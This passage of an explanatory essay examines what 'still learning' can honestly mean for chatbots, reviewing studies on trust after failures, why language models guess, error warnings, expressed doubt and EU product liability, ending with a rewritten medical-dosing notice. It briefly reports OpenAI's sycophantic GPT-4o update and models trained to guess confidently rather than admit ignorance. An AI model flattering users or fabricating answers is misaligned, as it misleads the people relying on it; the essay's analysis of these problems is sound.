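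### Why these studies can't isolate the effect of a description

None of the four studies randomly assigned people to read a company's statement, and most of the failures they covered were everyday errors that no company had publicly explained. The studies show how people cope with failures, but not whether calling a failure immaturity or a defect would have changed how they responded.

They also mostly leave out people who quit. Mittal and colleagues recruited people who often use agents, so anyone who gave up after a bad failure was unlikely to take part. Suppose that 100 people experience a failure. Sixty carry on and rate their willingness to delegate at 4, while 40 quit and would have rated it at 1. The true average is:

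(60 × 4 + 40 × 1) / 100 = 2.8

A survey of current users would give an average of 4. If people who had never experienced the failure averaged 3, experiencing it would appear to make people more willing to delegate, when it actually makes them slightly less willing. This could explain part of Mittal and colleagues' result. The same problem affects Beacock and colleagues' finding that people carry on after errors, because the researchers chose participants who were still using chatbots.

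Changes in the models also make comparisons over time difficult. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reported failures in which agents ignored instructions or departed from plans fell from 31% to 21%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and that people then gave them larger tasks, on which agents could waste more time and money. But the share can fall without any improvement if users report more failures of other kinds. For example, 30 such failures make up 30% of 100 reports but only 20% of 150.

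Google and OpenAI did not publish usage figures from before and after the incidents with their explanations, which would have helped show how users responded. Google said that AI Overviews had increased people's satisfaction with search, but it gave no number and did not separate the weeks before and after the bad publicity. OpenAI's most relevant evidence came from before the release, when users who tried the sycophantic update seemed to like it. Because that version told them what they wanted to hear, their reaction suggests that satisfaction or heavier use is not a reliable sign of well-founded trust.

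Even good usage figures would not show whether any returning users were responding to the developer's statement or to the repaired product. OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o in the same week that it published its two explanations, and xAI switched Grok's public account back on as it apologised.

A company could separate the two by giving different users different explanations of the same failure, as long as every version was true. After the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI could have told some users that "several changes combined to make the model too agreeable" and others that "we released the model despite our testers' doubts". It would have needed about 25,000 people per group, out of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 80% to 81% in the share who returned the following week. OpenAI would also have had to measure how often each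 group accepted flattering but wrong answers afterwards to find out whether either explanation made reliance more appropriate.

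## What honest communication of limitations would say

A company that says its chatbot is "still learning" could mean at least four things. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the company can be right about one and wrong about the rest.

### When "still learning" is true

| Claim | What would make it true | What a user could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| The system changes with use | Using it alters how it answers later | What changes, and for whom |
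| Its error rate has fallen | Newer versions make fewer errors on comparable questions | The figures for both versions |
| The maker is working on this failure | Someone at the company has the job of fixing it | A description of the repair and a date |
| Further development will remove the failure | The planned work addresses its cause | The cause, and tests of the repair |

The first claim is rarely true of a language model in the way users probably imagine. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to text. *Imperfections of Machine Learning* (Leffrang, 2025), a dissertation on how people take advice from algorithms, describes the usual machine learning process as training and storing a model in one stage, then retrieving it in a later stage to make predictions. Chatbots generally work this way too, so a model's weights usually stay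 fixed between releases, however many conversations it has.

The product around the model can still change. The maker can rewrite the system prompt or add a search tool. Many chatbots also have memory features, which save text such as "has kidney disease" and add it to the same user's later conversations. A memory feature might stop the chatbot from repeating its mistake with the man who took the wrong painkiller dose, but it wouldn't help the next patient with weak kidneys. Makers may also use conversations to train later models, so a company can learn from its users without changing the model they are talking to.

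The second claim is easier to check, but it has to be about the failure in question. Suppose a maker tests two versions of its chatbot on 1,000 medical questions:

| Version | Wrong on kidney questions | Wrong on other questions | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30 of 100 | 70 of 900 | 10% |
| New | 30 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 5% |

The maker could truthfully announce that it had halved the error rate even if patients with kidney disease were no safer. Each test should also use new questions of the same kind, since a model may do well on old questions because its training included them.

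Almost any company that can assign an engineer to the problem can truthfully make the third claim, but it isn't evidence that the work will succeed. The fourth is a forecast, so its reliability depends on how well the company understands the cause. Hallucination is a useful test case for the fourth claim because researchers have proposed a fairly detailed explanation of why language models keep making things up.

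### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern. Nothing about a stranger's name helps anyone work out their birthday, so a model that hasn't seen the date can't tell the right one from 364 plausible wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove a link between producing false statements and failing to recognise them. Leaving out some small correction terms, it is:

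rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging whether a text is valid

The judging task uses an equal mix of valid and invalid texts. The proof leads to an estimate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. This is because when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

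Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have been through just the first stage of training, although the title of an earlier, similar proof, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), seems to excuse every maker. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be useless for most purposes. Makers therefore have to decide how often a model should answer when it is unsure.

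In the second stage, makers train the model further to make it more useful, and they judge the results partly by its scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns on average:

no penalty for a wrong answer: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

one-point penalty for a wrong answer: 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

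When a test gives zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", guessing is the better policy. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests instead state a confidence target, t, in the question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is one point for a target of 50% and nine points for a target of 90%.

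The scoring also affects which model looks better. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 questions on a 100-question test. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 30. The other guesses and gets six of them right, so it scores 76 to the first model's 70 despite giving 24 false answers. If each false answer lost a point, it would score 52.

Nine of the ten well-known tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also criticizes the leading tests for this. It adds that training that rewards long, confident answers over accurate ones also encourages fabrication.

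Accident framing is partly right, because chance determines which wrong date the model gives, as the three attempts showed. But the model guesses because its training rewarded guessing, not because of a bug that could be repaired. Design framing fits best, although the maker doesn't control every incentive. A company that trained its model to admit ignorance could drop in rankings run by others, but it still chooses what its own training rewards. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which may prefer an explanation that spreads responsibility across the whole field.

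Immaturity framing fits some errors, because a better model removes them. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in steps before answering, counts letters reliably. But reasoning can't produce a stranger's birthday, so even a better model has to look it up or admit that it doesn't know. A company's promise to eliminate hallucination through further development is believable only if that development includes rewarding models for admitting what they don't know.

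### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review objections to using "hallucinate" for language models, which needn't have perceived anything. They warn that the word can make users think an AI knows the truth but is momentarily erratic, which frames its errors as accidents.

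Critics have proposed at least three replacements:

- *AI mirage*, from Mills and Angell, places the illusion in the user, who sees a reliability that isn't there.
- *Confabulation*, from Smith and colleagues, is the term for what some patients with memory loss do when they fill the gaps with invented details and believe them.
- *Bullshit*, from Hicks, Humphries and Slater, means speech or writing produced without any concern for whether it is true.

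Each of these terms also implies a theory of what went wrong. "Mirage" could suggest that the user should have known better. "Bullshit" doesn't quite match the cause that Kalai and colleagues describe, because right-or-wrong tests do reward true answers but don't penalize errors, so the model guesses like a student at the end of an exam. "Guess" is probably the most accurate word for what happens, though it is also borrowed from human behavior.

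The objection to "hallucination" may matter less than it did. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* quotes a dictionary that already defines the word as a false but plausible answer from an AI, and many users may never think of the medical meaning. Freire and colleagues accept such words as shorthand if it is clear what they cover. A company can avoid the problem in a notice to customers by writing "it made up an answer" instead.

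### Warnings and error rates

Whatever words a company uses to describe its system's failures, it can tell users how often they happen. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. They asked people to sort pictures of imaginary tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI suggested an answer for the first 60 samples and got ten wrong, always on samples with the same mix of cells (40% dark in the first experiment and 60% dark in the other two). Participants then sorted another 25 samples without the AI.

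In the first experiment, 175 students read one of three introductions to the AI. On the kind of sample that the AI got wrong, their average error rates were:

| Introduction | With the AI's advice | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

The only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no figure, in the second half of the assisted trials. The paper's abstract says that emphasising errors worked better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance.

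Reading that the AI was "20% wrong" did improve participants' decisions. They copied fewer of its mistakes and did no worse on the samples it got right, which is what appropriate reliance requires. But the AI was wrong 16.7% of the time, and people who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27.3% on average, compared with 22.3% for people who had read no figure and 35% for people who had read "80% correct". A message can apparently make people rely on a system more sensibly while making their estimate of its accuracy worse.

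The second experiment, with 198 people, replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Errors on the affected samples were about 17% with the warning and 30% without it while the AI was giving advice, and about 14% and 28% afterwards. The third, with 243 people, repeated this and added a group that never had the AI's help:

| Group | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples |
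|---|---|---|
| AI with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI | 4% | 6% |

This time, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice, and both the warned and unwarned groups did much worse than people working alone. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still helped afterwards, because the unwarned group still did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. But the two AI groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for a lasting benefit is weaker than that comparison suggests.

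Participants in these experiments could check the AI by looking at the picture. A patient can't see whether a dose is safe, so a warning gives them a reason to check but no way to do so unless it also names someone to ask.

Stating an AI's error or accuracy rate can also lower trust without any sign of better decisions. Vicente and Matute describe experiments by Kim and Song on a desert survival exercise, in which some people read that an AI had a 20% error rate, others read that it was 80% accurate, and the rest read neither. Both figures lowered trust and made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two.

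### Doubt about a single answer

A chatbot can also express doubt about one answer at a time. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right about half the questions. For one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…". For another, they began with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but…". Participants could look things up before answering. The estimated shares of correct answers were:

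| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

The overall figures come from a separate statistical model, so they aren't exact averages of the other two columns. "I'm not sure, but…" significantly raised accuracy overall. The breakdown was exploratory, but it suggests people resisted more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. The impersonal version had no significant effect on accuracy.

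Saying "I'm not sure, but…" also made people less willing to use the system (an average of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the AI that expressed no doubt), though their ratings of its trustworthiness hardly changed. Wanting to use it less was reasonable, since the AI was no more accurate than chance. A company that tracked only usage might judge the message a failure, even though it helped people give more correct answers.

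Kim and colleagues placed the phrases expressing doubt at random, so the phrases didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Even on wrong answers without such a phrase, people who had seen the phrases on other answers did better than people who never saw one (43.6% compared with 33.0%). The phrases seem to have worked partly as a general warning. Ideally, a chatbot would express doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong, but right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward this.

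People who worked without the AI did best of all, but that result depends on how bad the AI was. Suppose people reacted in the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time. Their accuracy would be:

AI without doubt: 0.9 × 88.5 + 0.1 × 33.0 = 83%

"I'm not sure, but…": 0.9 × 90.2 + 0.1 × 47.8 = 86%

no AI: 0.9 × 77.9 + 0.1 × 64.7 = 77%

With a system that good, people would get fewer answers right if a message persuaded them to stop using AI altogether, but a phrase that only made them more careful would still help a little.

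Not everyone took the phrase as a sign to check the answer. More than half of the participants who saw either version thought the AI had been unable to answer the question properly, a sensible reading. But one participant thought the AI was expressing uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility". Users could easily suspect the same motive behind "still learning".

### Disclosing what a system leaves out

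Admitting a limitation doesn't always make people rely on a system less. Leffrang reports ten experiments with 1,428 participants in total. One, with 94 people, was based on the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema without accounting for the leg he has just broken. Participants made predictions with advice that left out a relevant fact. Knowing about the omission didn't make them take less advice, and they relied more on the algorithm.

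Leffrang treats this as evidence that disclosing an imperfection can reduce algorithm aversion. But Meehl's point was that anyone who knows about the broken leg should overrule the formula. A chatbot that leaves out kidney function when recommending a dose has the same weakness, and a patient who trusted the dose more after reading about the omission would be in greater danger.

Another of Leffrang's experiments did measure whether people's decisions improved. In it, 239 people forecast COVID-19 hospital figures from graphs, with an algorithm's forecast to help them. The graphs showed the algorithm's uncertainty to different degrees, from hidden to overemphasised. People were most confident in the algorithm, followed its advice most and made the smallest errors when the uncertainty was visible but not overwhelming. The effect also depended on how well people could read graphs and how much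 they knew about the subject.

In two further experiments with 120 people, changing only what the algorithm was called made no significant difference to how much advice they took.

### What the law calls a defect

Some of these distinctions will soon matter in court under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than first published (Official Journal of the European Union, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026).

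Under Article 7 of the text published by the Council of the European Union, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This definition is much broader than defect framing. A chatbot with no bugs could be defective because of a decision its maker made, or because the maker released it too early. The directive's recitals, which explain how to interpret its articles, address several arguments a maker might make in its defence.

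| The maker's argument | The directive's answer |
|---|---|
| "We warned people that it makes mistakes." | Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. |
| "It picked that up after we released it." | The maker stays liable for defects that arise later from updates or machine learning under its control. |
| "We didn't know." | What matters is whether anyone could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible. |
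| "The new version is better." | Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. |

The third answer describes the state-of-knowledge defence, also called the development risk defence. The maker must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was under its control, not just that the maker itself was unaware of it. "Still learning" would therefore be a weak defence in a case about a wrong painkiller dose, because doctors have long known that kidney disease changes safe doses and researchers have published many examples of chatbots making things up. Member states can remove the defence for some types of product.

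Continued learning can even extend how long a maker is liable. Under the directive, a system that learns enough to change substantially counts as a new product from that moment, and the usual ten-year limit on liability starts again.

The directive leaves some questions to the courts. It doesn't count information as a product, so a maker could argue that a wrong dose is only bad information, and a patient could reply that the software that produced it was unsafe. Courts can also reduce compensation if the injured person was negligent. A notice that told people exactly what to avoid might count against someone who ignored it, but "still learning" gives users little idea what to do differently.

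Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a factually correct claim can still be misleading if its presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer into a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A company that advertised a chatbot as "always learning" could breach the directive if customers paid for it believing that their corrections changed the model.

### Whether to use the phrase at all

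There is a reasonable case for describing failures as immaturity. The description is sometimes true, as the letter-counting example shows, and people who assume that software never improves may abandon a system shortly before it becomes useful. In the call-centre experiment, seeing the software improve mostly stopped people from giving it too little weight. The description is also short enough to put next to every answer, which helps because few people will read a long explanation before asking a question.

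The phrase doesn't commit the company to any of the four claims. It doesn't specify a failure or a date, so nothing that happens later could prove it false, and a company could leave it on a product for ten years. If a failure comes from a choice about what training rewards, the company can keep developing the system indefinitely without making that failure less common.

Evidence of improvement seems to win people back for good reasons, and a company that has such evidence can publish it. "It gave a wrong dose in 9% of our tests last year and 2% this year" gives a former user a better reason to return than "still learning" does. Companies are probably most tempted to say "still learning" when a product is new and they have no figures yet. The honest statement then is "we haven't measured how often this is wrong", which gives people a reason to be careful now.

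A fair rule would allow a company to use the phrase only if it can say which of the four claims it means and what result would lead it to remove the phrase. This would exclude most standing notices but allow the phrase for a product with a published record of falling errors.

### A notice rewritten

Suppose the chatbot that gave the man the wrong painkiller dose carries the notice "Our assistant is still learning about medicines and can make mistakes." The revised notice below assumes that the error happened because the maker chose to have the chatbot answer immediately, and its figures are invented.

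The warning gives error rates for people with poor kidney function, because an average over all users would hide the danger to them. It gives two rates because small details in a question can change how often a chatbot fails, as the tests on insulin advice showed. Both rates are far above the level at which checking the answers is worthwhile. No warning would make such a product safe, so the company has also switched off the dangerous answers.

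The last paragraph sets a test that the new version could fail. If a chatbot gave unsafe doses in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 5%

A clean result would therefore be good evidence that the true rate was below 1%, provided the company didn't keep repeating the test until it passed.

> Until 4 December 2026, our assistant often recommended unsafe doses of this painkiller to people with poor kidney function. One person went to hospital, and we are sorry. We have since run 1,000 test conversations about people with poor kidney function. The assistant recommended too much in 410 of the 500 conversations (82%) where the person didn't mention their kidneys, and in 45 of the 500 (9%) where they did. This happened because we built the assistant to answer without first asking about kidney function. We didn't test it on people with kidney disease before we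 released it. We have switched off its dose recommendations for this painkiller. If you have kidney problems and are following a dose it gave you, speak to a doctor or pharmacist before you take any more. We haven't tested its doses for other medicines, so check those with a pharmacist too. We are building a version that asks about kidney function first. An outside laboratory will test it in 300 new conversations, and we will publish the result by 1 March 2027, whatever it is. We will switch dose recommendations back on only if none of the 300 contains an unsafe dose.
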